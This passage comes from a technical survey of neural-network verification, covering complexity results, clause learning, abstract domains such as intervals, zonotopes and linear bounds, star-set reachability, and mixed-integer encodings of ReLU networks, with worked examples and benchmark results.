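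ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5.

This equals |r − 0.5| − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. Requiring all these outputs to be zero and the clause count to be k gives a verification query that has a solution exactly when the 3-SAT formula does. The network is not much larger than the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

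Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In a separate result, they proved the same for networks whose weights and constants can only be zero, one negative value or one positive value. The problem can therefore be hard without depth or finely tuned weights. Without ReLUs it is no longer hard, because a network of purely linear layers leads to a linear program.

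Strictly speaking, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. Bollig says that the opposite question, whether the property holds, is coNP-complete. A counterexample is short evidence that a property fails, but most complexity theorists expect that true properties do not always have equally short evidence.

### What an algorithm can decide at all

Asking whether some input breaks a property requires only "there is". Bollig's specification language also allows "for every" and "there is" to alternate, so it can express, for example, that a network can produce every possible output (for every y there is an x with f(x) = y). Such questions are still decidable for ReLU networks, because each network translates into linear real arithmetic in polynomial time and Bollig's automata decide the resulting formula. This can take an enormous amount of computation. Bollig cites a doubly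 exponential upper bound on the size of the smallest automata of a suitable kind, and he recommends the simpler fragment with only "there is" because solvers handle it efficiently in practice.

Verification may be undecidable for networks with other activation functions. Bollig considers networks that may use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU. He proves that deciding their specifications is equivalent to deciding real arithmetic with multiplication and the exponential function. Whether any algorithm can do that is an open question known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Albarghouthi writes that functions such as the exponential and the cosine make satisfiability undecidable. This is correct for the cosine, because its regularly spaced zeros can be used to define the whole numbers in a formula, but the question is still open for the exponential alone.

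Verifying recurrent networks is undecidable because they carry a state from step to step, and a single real number in that state can hold an arbitrarily long string of digits. This gives the networks enough memory to imitate a general-purpose computer, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a computer will ever reach a given state.

### Learning from contradictions

Modern SAT and SMT solvers get much of their speed from conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver finds the choices responsible and adds a clause that forbids making them together. The better version of DPLL modulo theories did this on the small network when it kept only a1 = z1 and a2 = z2.

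NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, applies DPLL modulo theories to neural networks. It uses a true-or-false variable for the state of each ReLU, learns clauses from contradictions as a SAT solver does, and relies mainly on bound propagation where older solvers run simplex. Ladner and colleagues list it fourth among the thirteen tools at VNN-COMP 2026. This ranking shows that a design based on DPLL modulo theories can compete with the leading verifiers, but it doesn't measure the value of clause learning, because the tools differ in too many other ways.

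A verifier can also reuse learned clauses in later queries. For instance, to find the largest radius at which a classifier is robust, one verifies the same network at a series of radii. Verifiers usually start each query from scratch. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, instead store every combination of ReLU states that the search has refuted and reuse it in later queries.

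Reusing a clause from an earlier query is sound only if the later query is narrower, meaning that its inputs and forbidden outputs lie within those of the earlier one. In the small network with the constant 2.5 and radius 1, no input with both neurons active gives a margin of zero or less, because x1 would have to reach 1.25. The clause that rules out this combination also holds at radius 0.5. It is false at radius 1.5, because the input (1.3, 0) makes both neurons active and has a margin of −0.1. A search for the largest robust radius may raise or lower the radius between queries, so in the method of Elsaleh and colleagues each query inherits clauses only from queries with larger radii.

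The implementation extends Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. Whenever bound propagation leaves a case undecided, CaDiCaL checks the current ReLU states against the stored clauses. This check can show that the clauses already rule out the case or that they force the states of more ReLUs.

| Task | Average time without reuse | Average time with reuse | Solved without reuse | Solved with reuse | Clauses stored per task | Cases refuted or states forced per task |
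|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust radius, 1,000 digit images | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 160 | 185 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input region, 491 spacecraft-docking queries | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 489 | 491 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

The second task had the larger speedup, 1.92 against 1.35. In that task, the verifier halves the input region whenever it runs out of time, so everything it learned about the whole region still applies to both halves. The 491 queries are a favourable selection, since Elsaleh and colleagues left out another 189 that needed no splitting and could not have benefited. Marabou was also not among the thirteen tools at VNN-COMP 2026, and a faster verifier might have less repeated work to avoid.

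Most stored clauses had no visible effect. A likely reason is that each clause lists every split on the path to the contradiction, so it applies only when a later search repeats nearly all of them. Clauses that list only the splits responsible for the contradiction should apply more often, although finding those splits takes extra time.

In a third task, Elsaleh and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that alone determine how a traffic sign is classified. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. On those, reuse reduced the average set from 848.5 pixels to 844.2. For roughly the first 20 seconds, the new method was sometimes slightly behind because recording clauses took time.

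## Verification by propagating sets through the network

The methods in this section run the network on the whole input set at once and check the resulting set of outputs against the property, whereas an SMT solver searches for one input that violates it. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this idea to program analysis in 1977 as abstract interpretation. Control engineers call a closely related idea reachability analysis.

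One pass through the network covers infinitely many inputs. With the simplest kind of set, the pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network on a single input. The running time is predictable because there is no search. The result can be proved correct with one short proof for each kind of operation in the network. The tradeoff is that most of these methods are incomplete.

### Sets, domains and transformers

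For a function f and a set of inputs X, let f(X) be the set of all outputs f(x) with x in X. This extension of f to sets is called its set semantics. If we could compute f(X) when X is the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, we would only have to check that every output in f(X) satisfies the postcondition. The exact set is usually too complicated for this, so we use only shapes we can describe with a few numbers, such as boxes. A family of such shapes is called an abstract domain. An abstract transformer f♯ takes one shape from the domain and returns another, and it is sound if f♯(X) always contains f(X).

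Soundness is easy to prove for a single operation. If x lies between l and u, and y lies between l′ and u′, then x + y lies between l + l′ and u + u′, so adding the endpoints is a sound transformer for addition. Sound transformers also compose, so applying one for each operation in turn gives a sound transformer for the whole network, and a deeper network needs no new proof. *TorchLean* (2026) contains an interval evaluator for a small class of ReLU networks, with a soundness proof checked by the proof assistant Lean.

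The precondition must also be represented in the abstract domain. A box describes an ℓ∞ ball exactly, but a Euclidean ball is round, so a verifier that uses boxes has to enclose it in a larger one. Albarghouthi gives the example of checking that replacing words with synonyms never changes a film review's classification from positive to negative. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with the length of the review. If each word is represented by a number, the verifier can instead use the range from the smallest to the largest number among its synonyms. The resulting box includes points that match no sentence, so the analysis is less precise but still sound.

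### Intervals

The interval domain stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The lower bound of a weighted sum is the total of each positive weight times its input's lower bound and each negative weight times its input's upper bound. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its transformer takes [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the small network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2], so a1 and a2 both lie in [0, 2]. These intervals give the margin m = 2.5 − a1 − a2 a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds, but the interval bound is too loose to prove it. For g = a1 + a2 − x1, the interval lower bound is −1, while the true minimum is 0.

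Every interval here is exact. Each neuron can output 2, but the first does so only at the input (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the two pre-activations can never add up to more than 2. The interval domain cannot record this constraint because it bounds each neuron separately. The pairs (a1, a2) that the network can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The intervals describe the square around it, and the bound of −1.5 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2), which no input reaches.

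### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of shared inputs by representing every neuron as a sum of the same noise terms, which are variables that can take any value from −1 to 1. We start with x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, which gives z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. This step loses no precision, and adding the two expressions correctly cancels e2.

The ReLU is harder. If l ≥ 0, its output equals its input, and if u ≤ 0, its output is 0. When the neuron is unstable, with l < 0 < u, a zonotope has to enclose the bent graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines. The lower line can be λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1, since λz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The upper line has to rise above the graph at both ends of the range. It must therefore exceed the lower line by at least −λl, the gap at z = l, and by at least (1 − λ)u, the gap at z = u. The larger of these is smallest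 when they are equal, at

λ = u / (u − l).

The vertical distance between the lines is then −ul / (u − l). Half of this distance, η, becomes the coefficient of a new noise term e:

a = λz + η + ηe, with η = −ul / (2(u − l)).

With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and η are 0.5, so each ReLU in the small network becomes a = z/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e. The two neurons need separate noise terms, e3 and e4, because their errors can differ. Adding them up gives

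a1 + a2 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4,

m = 1.5 − e1 − 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4,

g = 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4.

Setting every noise term to its worst value gives m ≥ −0.5 and g ≥ 0. The bound on m is tighter than the interval bound by 1 but still too weak to prove the property. The bound on g is exact because e1 cancels.

Zonotopes sometimes give looser bounds than intervals. Their upper bound on m is 3.5, while intervals give the exact value of 2.5. The lower line λz is negative when z is negative, so the zonotope includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. A verifier can run both domains and keep the tighter bound for each neuron.

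The noise terms are also useful for checking the postcondition. Albarghouthi gives an example with two output scores, 2 + e1 and 4 + e1 + e2. Their intervals, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap, so they do not determine which score is higher. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels e1 and leaves 2 + e2, which is at least 1, so the second score is always higher.

### Linear bound propagation

Two groups introduced the next method under different names, CROWN (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019). *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two as mathematically identical. The method bounds each neuron with one linear function from below and another from above, and these functions no longer have to be parallel.

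For an unstable ReLU, the best upper line is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), since the graph of a ReLU never rises above a line that joins two of its points. This gives

a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line is αz, where α is 0 or 1. If α is 0, the area between the two lines is u(u − l)/2, and if α is 1, it is −l(u − l)/2. CROWN chooses the α that gives the smaller area, so α = 1 when u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise. *Certified but Private* (2026), which builds cryptographic proofs of such bounds, uses the same rule and notes that either slope is valid.

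The calculation runs backwards from the output. To bound the margin from below, we replace each a that has a negative coefficient with its upper line and each a that has a positive coefficient with its lower line. Both neurons have a coefficient of −1 in m, and their upper lines are z/2 + 1, so

m ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1.

The smallest value of 0.5 − x1 on the square is −0.5. For a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution at each layer until only the inputs remain. The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound every hidden neuron in the same way, starting from the first layer.

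The result for g is worse. The coefficients of z1 and z2 are both positive, so the lower bound uses their lower lines. With slope 1 for both neurons we get g ≥ z1 + z2 − x1 ≥ x1, with slope 0 we get g ≥ −x1, and mixing the slopes gives x2 or −x2. Each of these functions falls to −1 somewhere on the square, so slopes of 0 or 1 give no better bound than intervals. A slope of 0.5 for both neurons would give g ≥ 0, which is why later tools optimise the slopes.

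The value 0.5 is also the slope λ of the zonotope transformer. When linear bound propagation uses λ as its lower slope, it encloses the ReLU between the same parallel lines as a zonotope and gives the same bounds. ConvDual also uses these parallel lines, which is why it matched Ai2 with zonotopes in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

### What each domain costs

Running a fully connected layer with n inputs and n neurons on a single input takes n² multiplications. The table compares this with the computation each domain requires. The noise terms include those from the input and one for each unstable ReLU so far.

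| Domain | m at least | g at least | Multiplications for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | −1 | 2n² |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 | 0 | (k + 1)n², with k noise terms |
| Linear bounds, lower slope 0 or 1 | −0.5 | −1 | about 2(d − 1)n³ in layer d, from the second layer on |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0 | |

In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons per layer, propagating intervals through the second layer takes two million multiplications. Zonotopes and linear bounds each take up to about two billion, as many as evaluating that layer on 2,000 separate input vectors. These are matrix products, which graphics processors handle well. Zonotopes need more computation as depth increases because noise terms accumulate, and Albarghouthi notes that implementations occasionally remove some of them, which reduces precision. Linear bounds also need more computation because each one must be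 substituted back through more layers.

Ladner and colleagues ranked α,β-CROWN first at VNN-COMP 2026. The tool's bound-propagation library supports convolutions, recurrent networks and transformers, as well as activation functions such as the sigmoid and trigonometric functions. To add an operation, a user only needs to supply a valid lower and upper bound for it.

### Star sets and exact reachability

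A star set has a centre and a list of directions, like a zonotope. A list of linear inequalities constrains the coefficients of the directions, whereas in a zonotope each coefficient ranges freely from −1 to 1. A star can therefore represent any bounded convex region with flat faces. Albarghouthi's polyhedron domain uses the same representation. A linear layer transforms the centre and the directions and leaves the inequalities unchanged, so this step is exact.

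Exact reachability splits the star in two at an unstable ReLU. One copy gains the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps the neuron's value, while the other gains z ≤ 0 and sets the value to 0. Both operations are exact, so the two stars together contain only the values the network can reach, and all of them.

In the small network, the first neuron splits the square along the line x1 + x2 = 0, and the second splits each half along x1 − x2 = 0. The resulting four stars are the triangles from the hand calculation, and a linear program finds the smallest margin on each. Each star's coefficients are still the original inputs x1 and x2, so a solution with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample, and exact reachability is therefore complete.

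The number of stars can double at every unstable ReLU, up to the same 2^U as before. In practice it is often much lower, because a neuron that is unstable on the whole input set may be stable on a smaller star and need no split there. The stars are independent, so many processors can work on them at once.

Two tools built on star sets entered VNN-COMP 2026. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came fifth of thirteen. It can also avoid splitting by enclosing each unstable ReLU in a triangle defined by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the upper line used in CROWN. On the small network these triangles give m ≥ −0.5 and g ≥ 0, but each bound requires solving a linear program. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, came eleventh. It uses zonotopes to identify stable neurons with little computation before solving linear programs, and it ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

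### From AI2 to DeepPoly

Albarghouthi credits Gehr and colleagues with the first use of zonotopes on neural networks, in the analyser AI2 (2018). AI2 could analyse convolutional networks, which the SMT-based tools of the time could not handle.

DeepZ (Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ReLU transformer derived above and similar ones for the sigmoid and tanh. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons and a radius of 0.1, it reached a verification accuracy of 97 per cent, taking 133 seconds on average. Reluplex sometimes ran for hours on the aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. This comparison is unfair to Reluplex, however, because it would eventually settle every query, whereas DeepZ leaves the remaining images undecided.

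DeepPoly replaced the parallel lines with separate lower and upper ones. It also proved robustness to rotation by cutting the range of angles into small pieces and bounding the output on each piece.

These results depended heavily on the network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, report that for ordinarily trained networks, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images that withstand attack. Researchers therefore began to train networks to have tight bounds, usually interval bounds, but these networks were much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network in 2019 for a radius of 8/255 was 49.49 per cent accurate and provably robust on 32.04 per cent of images, while ordinary networks were more than 95 per cent accurate. This raised the question of whether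 intervals themselves were the obstacle.

### Networks that intervals can certify

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that interval analysis can bound accurately on every box in the region. For each box, the analysis returns the range of f with each endpoint off by at most δ. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees this accuracy only for single points.

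The theorem is possible because the width of the intervals depends on how the network is written as well as the function it computes. Consider a ramp that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. The networks ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) both compute it exactly. For x between 0 and 2, intervals give [0, 1] for the first, which is exact, and [−1, 2] for the second. The second interval is too wide because that network has no outer ReLU to cut off values below 0, and because the interval calculation treats its two ReLUs as if they varied independently.

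The general proof uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the graph of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each one. Clipping keeps each small network's output within the height of its slice, even in interval arithmetic, so each slice adds at most that much error. The proof sets the slice height and arranges the small networks so that at most four slices contribute any error.

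In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. They also showed that it offers little practical help, because the networks in the proof are exponentially large and, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. A single fast interval pass through such a network gives the approximate range of the original function. Wang and colleagues prove that finding this range is harder than any NP-complete problem, so the hard part of the computation must happen when the network is constructed.

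### Properties that intervals cannot prove

Mirman and colleagues found a limit of interval analysis that applies to every ReLU network. Their data set has three points on a line: −2 and 2 are labelled negative, and 0 is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, is one such classifier. However, interval analysis cannot prove this robustness for any ReLU network, whatever its size.

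On the box from −r to r, the simple network's smallest output is 1 − r, but interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r because it allows both ReLUs to reach r at once. The proof therefore succeeds only for r below 0.5. Another network can allow proofs at larger radii, but no network allows them at every radius below 1. Any continuous classifier that is robust at all these radii must output 0 at both x = −1 and x = 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, some box strictly between them has an interval result that includes this value. Here the value is 0, so intervals cannot show that the output on that box is positive.

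The two theorems are compatible because for each radius below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999, some network exists that intervals can certify, but no single network works for all of these radii. Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result helps to explain the poor accuracy of provably robust networks. That seems doubtful for the general theorem, since benchmarks use a fixed radius and do not require proofs right up to the decision boundary. A more plausible cause is the amount of computation needed to find a suitable network, which Wang and colleagues studied.

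For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit at a fixed radius. They consider points spaced 2 apart on a line, with labels alternating between 1 and −1, and networks that output exactly these labels at the points. At a radius of 0.5, intervals cannot certify any such network for nine or more points. A ReLU that becomes active as the input x grows stays active, so neurons that activate later have to cancel the slopes of earlier ones. The slopes cancel in the network's output, but the interval calculation adds up their sizes.

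More precise domains remove only some of these limits. Baader and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise linear functions can be written as a ReLU network on which a given domain is exact for every box. For functions of one variable, such a network exists for intervals if the function only rises or only falls. For linear bounds and triangles, one also exists if the function is convex, as |x| is. With two variables, no such network exists even for triangles and a function as simple as max(x1, x2). For example, if the function is written as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, triangles give an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. Evaluating the function at two corners of the box gives its exact range, so the failure comes from enclosing each ReLU separately.

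All these theorems assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute with rounding, as real software does. The 2019 construction fails as written, because the small network it uses to find the smaller of two numbers no longer works correctly with rounding. The 2025 paper uses a different construction to prove a stronger theorem, that for any function rounded to floating-point numbers, some network has exact interval analysis on every box with coordinates in [−1, 1]. The limit for three points disappears because a computer has only finitely many numbers between −1 and 1, so a function on them can jump from positive to negative without passing through 0.

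A corollary is that any robust floating-point classifier has an equivalent network that interval analysis can certify, but this doesn't provide a practical way to train one. Hwang and colleagues report that the best provably robust networks have below 63 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 99 per cent for ordinary networks.

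## Verification as exact optimisation with integer variables

Propagating a set through the network gives a lower bound on the margin but doesn't show how far that bound is from the true minimum. Exact optimisation finds that minimum. It encodes the network, the input set and the margin as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi searches for the input with the smallest margin.

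The minimum shows whether the property holds and by how much. For the small network it is 0.5, so the property would still hold if we lowered the constant 2.5 to any number above 2. A solver that runs out of time is still useful, because throughout the search it keeps a lower bound on the minimum and the best input found so far. If the lower bound is −0.1 and the best input has a margin of 0.3, the property is undecided, but no input in the set has a margin below −0.1. An SMT solver stopped early returns only "unknown", however many cases it has refuted.

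Margins from different networks are hard to compare, since multiplying every output score by ten multiplies the margin by ten without changing any decision. The smallest perturbation that changes the decision doesn't depend on this scale, and a MILP can compute it too.

### From a verdict to a minimum and back

Minimising the margin gives a verdict, and a series of verdicts can also give the minimum. Asking whether m is greater than some number t on the whole set is an ordinary verification question with the margin m − t. In the small network, the minimum lies between −1.5, the lower bound from intervals, and 2.5, the margin at the origin. We first ask whether m is above 0.5 everywhere, and it is not, because the margin at (1, 0) is exactly 0.5. We then ask whether m is above −0.5 everywhere, and it is. Each answer halves the remaining range, so twenty answers reduce its width from 4 to about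 0.000004.

If we need only the verdict, the solver can stop as soon as its lower bound on the margin is positive or it finds an input with a margin of zero or less. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, point out that the lower bound distinguishes this approach from local search, which can find bad inputs but cannot guarantee that none exist.

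### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Suppose the pre-activation z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. We introduce a binary variable d, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and require

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·d

a ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d = 0, the first and third constraints give a = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth requires only z ≥ l, which we already know. If d = 1, the second and fourth constraints give a = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third requires only z ≤ u. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, a) with a = ReLU(z). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to whole networks by applying it to each neuron.

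In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The full program is to minimise m = 2.5 − a1 − a2 subject to

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2

a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a1 ≤ 2·d1, a1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − d1)

a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2, a2 ≤ 2·d2, a2 ≤ z2 + 2(1 − d2)

d1 and d2 are each 0 or 1.

The four choices of d1 and d2 are the four activation patterns, and the minimum is 0.5, as before.

A solver starts by letting d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Adding the two upper constraints on each neuron gives 2a ≤ z + 2, or

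a ≤ z/2 + 1.

This is the upper line that linear bound propagation uses, and it gives the same bound, m ≥ 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5. The linear program reaches −0.5 at the input (1, 0), with d1 = d2 = 0.75 and a1 = a2 = 1.5, although both neurons actually output 1 there. To close the gap between −0.5 and 0.5, the solver must restrict the binary variables to 0 or 1 using branch and bound.

### Choosing the constants

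The constants l and u are often called big-M constants, because a modeller who doesn't know the range of z may simply insert a large number M. Suppose we use −100 and 100 instead of −2 and 2. With d restricted to 0 or 1, the encoding is still exact, and the minimum is still 0.5. The relaxed constraints now give only a ≤ z/2 + 50, however, so the lower bound becomes

m ≥ 2.5 − 100 − x1 ≥ −98.5.

The solver starts 99 below the true minimum instead of 1 below it, so it can rule out fewer cases without examining them further. Tight pre-activation bounds therefore greatly affect solving time.

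*Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026), a tutorial on decision problems that contain a trained network, warns against constants that are too large or too small. Constants that are too large cause numerical errors. For example, if a solver accepts d = 0.00001 as zero and u is 1,000,000, an inactive neuron can output 10. Constants that are too small exclude real behaviour. For example, (1, 0) is a counterexample for the altered network, with 1.5 in place of 2.5. If we wrongly set u to 0.7, neither neuron can output more than 0.7, so the margin appears to be at least 0.1 and the solver reports that the false property holds. Many solvers accept indicator constraints, such as "if d = 0 then a ≤ 0", and work out the constants themselves.

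### Computing bounds before solving

Bounds are most valuable when they prove a neuron stable, because a stable neuron needs no binary variable. As in linear bound propagation, the verifier computes bounds layer by layer, starting with the first. To bound a neuron as tightly as possible, it can solve the same kind of MILP with that neuron's pre-activation as the objective, but doing this for every neuron may take longer than solving the original problem.

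In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) reduce this work with progressive bound tightening. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic. If this leaves the neuron unstable, it solves linear programs with the binary variables relaxed. It stops once the bounds show that the neuron is stable, because tighter bounds would not simplify the encoding further. For the first layer, it uses only interval arithmetic, which is already exact there when the inputs form a box.

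Suppose we add a neuron with pre-activation a1 + a2 − c to the small network. Intervals give an upper bound of 4 on a1 + a2, the linear program gives 3, and a MILP gives the true maximum of 2. If c = 4.5, intervals are enough to prove the neuron inactive. If c = 3.5, the verifier needs the linear program, and if c = 2.5, it needs the MILP.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MIPVerify as using all three methods in this order, although Tjeng and colleagues stopped at linear programs in their experiments. They also note that the solver can stop early on a MILP used for bounding, because its best bound so far is always valid.

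### Maximums and alternatives

Max-pooling layers, which are common in image networks, output the largest of several values. To encode y = max(v1, …, vk), Tjeng and colleagues give each value a binary variable di and require exactly one of these variables to be 1. The constraints are

y ≥ vi

y ≤ vi + (1 − di)(Ui − li),

where li is the lower bound of vi and Ui is the largest upper bound among the other values. When di = 1, these give y = vi. When di = 0, the second constraint has no effect. A value whose upper bound is below another value's lower bound can never be the maximum, so the verifier drops it. With ranges [0, 1], [2, 5] and [3, 4], for instance, it drops the first value.

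These constants are calculated as if the values were unrelated, even though they usually depend on the same inputs. For example, if the values are 10x and 9x, with x between −1 and 1, their ranges are [−10, 10] and [−9, 9], so the constant Ui − li is 19 for both. But the two values never differ by more than 1, and the encoding of Anderson and colleagues uses this smaller number.

Robustness involves the same operation at the output, because a counterexample only needs one wrong label to score at least as high as the correct one. One can solve a separate MILP for each wrong label, or encode the highest wrong score as a maximum and solve one program. More generally, each alternative in an "or" can have its own binary variable, with a large constant that switches its inequalities off when the variable is 0. Tjeng and colleagues first drop any label whose score cannot be the highest, then combine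 the rest. Liu and colleagues note that optimisation methods usually require the set of forbidden outputs to be convex, which is probably why these methods only had to rule out one wrong label in their comparison.

### The smallest perturbation that changes a decision

So far the input set has been fixed and the margin has been the objective. To find the smallest perturbation, we reverse the roles by requiring a margin of zero or less and minimising the distance from the original input. For the altered network, with the origin as the original input, the program is to minimise r subject to

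−r ≤ x1 ≤ r, −r ≤ x2 ≤ r

1.5 − a1 − a2 ≤ 0

and the constraints that describe the network. As in the hand calculation, the answer is r = 0.75, reached at (0.75, 0) among other inputs.

This measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm. For the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes in the coordinates, each coordinate gets a variable at least as large as its absolute change, and the objective is the sum of these variables. For the Euclidean norm, the objective is a sum of squares, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs. None of the three norms requires extra binary variables. In this example, all three give 0.75.

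A verifier that only checks fixed radii can also find the minimum r by bisection. Minimising r directly requires solving only one program, but the bounds l and u must then hold for every input the solver might consider, so they are looser than bounds for a small ball. If the solver stops early, its lower bound on r is still a radius within which the decision cannot change.

### Results from MIPVerify

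Several groups had already used MILPs to verify ReLU networks. Three of them replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. This doesn't loosen the encoding in the small network, where l = −2 and u = 2. But if l = −2 and u = 0.1, the relaxed encoding with M = 2 allows an output of 1 at z = 0, while the separate constants keep the output below 0.1.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and a perturbation radius of 0.1. MIPVerify averaged 3.5 seconds per image. With symmetric constants it took 4,598 seconds, nearly all spent computing bounds. Skipping the interval step raised the average from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. Computing the bounds once for all possible images, instead of for the box around each one, raised it to 58 seconds, not counting an initial hour of preparation.

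They also compared MIPVerify with Reluplex at finding the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong label, and found MIPVerify two to three orders of magnitude faster. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so different hardware may account for part of the gap. Katz and colleagues had earlier found Reluplex faster than Gurobi on most of their aircraft queries. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ and Gurobi's speed depends heavily on the bounds it receives.

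The main result was an exact measurement of robustness. For the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38 per cent of the 10,000 test images and proved that none existed for the rest. The PGD attack had found counterexamples for 4.11 per cent, and the best earlier proofs had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82 per cent. PGD therefore missed 27 vulnerable images. For a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, it missed 976, although more restarts would probably have found some of these.

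Network size was a poor predictor of verification time. The table gives averages per image, with a radius of 0.1 for digits and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, digits | Linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, digits | PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
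| Large convolutional, digits | Linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, digits | Semidefinite-programming bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| Residual, photographs | Linear-programming bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but training on a provable bound left far fewer unstable neurons than training on attacks, and verification was almost 40 times faster. The smallest network took longest to verify. Tjeng and colleagues cut its average time to 70 seconds by setting the smallest 80 per cent of its first-layer weights and 25 per cent of its second-layer weights to zero, which raised the test error only from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent.

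The residual network, with 100,000 ReLUs, was by far the largest that any complete method had handled, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of images. However, training had made this network easy to verify, and it was too inaccurate to be useful, misclassifying 73 per cent of images even without perturbation.

### Stronger constraints for each neuron

The four ReLU constraints are as tight as possible if we know only the range of z. Anderson and colleagues showed that tighter constraints exist if we also consider the inputs used to compute z. In the small network, the input (1, −1) gives z1 = 0, so the first neuron outputs 0, but the relaxed encoding allows any output up to z1/2 + 1 = 1. This error grows with the number of inputs and can reach 39.2 for a neuron that adds 784 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1.

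Anderson and colleagues derived the additional constraints that make the encoding of a single neuron as tight as possible. There is one upper constraint for every subset of the neuron's inputs. For the first neuron of the small network, the empty set gives a1 ≤ 2·d1 and the full set gives a1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 − d1), which we already had. The other two subsets give

a1 ≤ x1 + 1 and a1 ≤ x2 + 1.

For the second neuron, the new constraints are a2 ≤ x1 + 1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding a1 ≤ x2 + 1 to a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so m ≥ 0.5. This is the exact minimum, and the linear program now proves the property without fixing either binary variable. For larger networks, the linear program's bound is usually below the exact minimum, because the constraints are the tightest possible for each neuron but not for the network as a whole.

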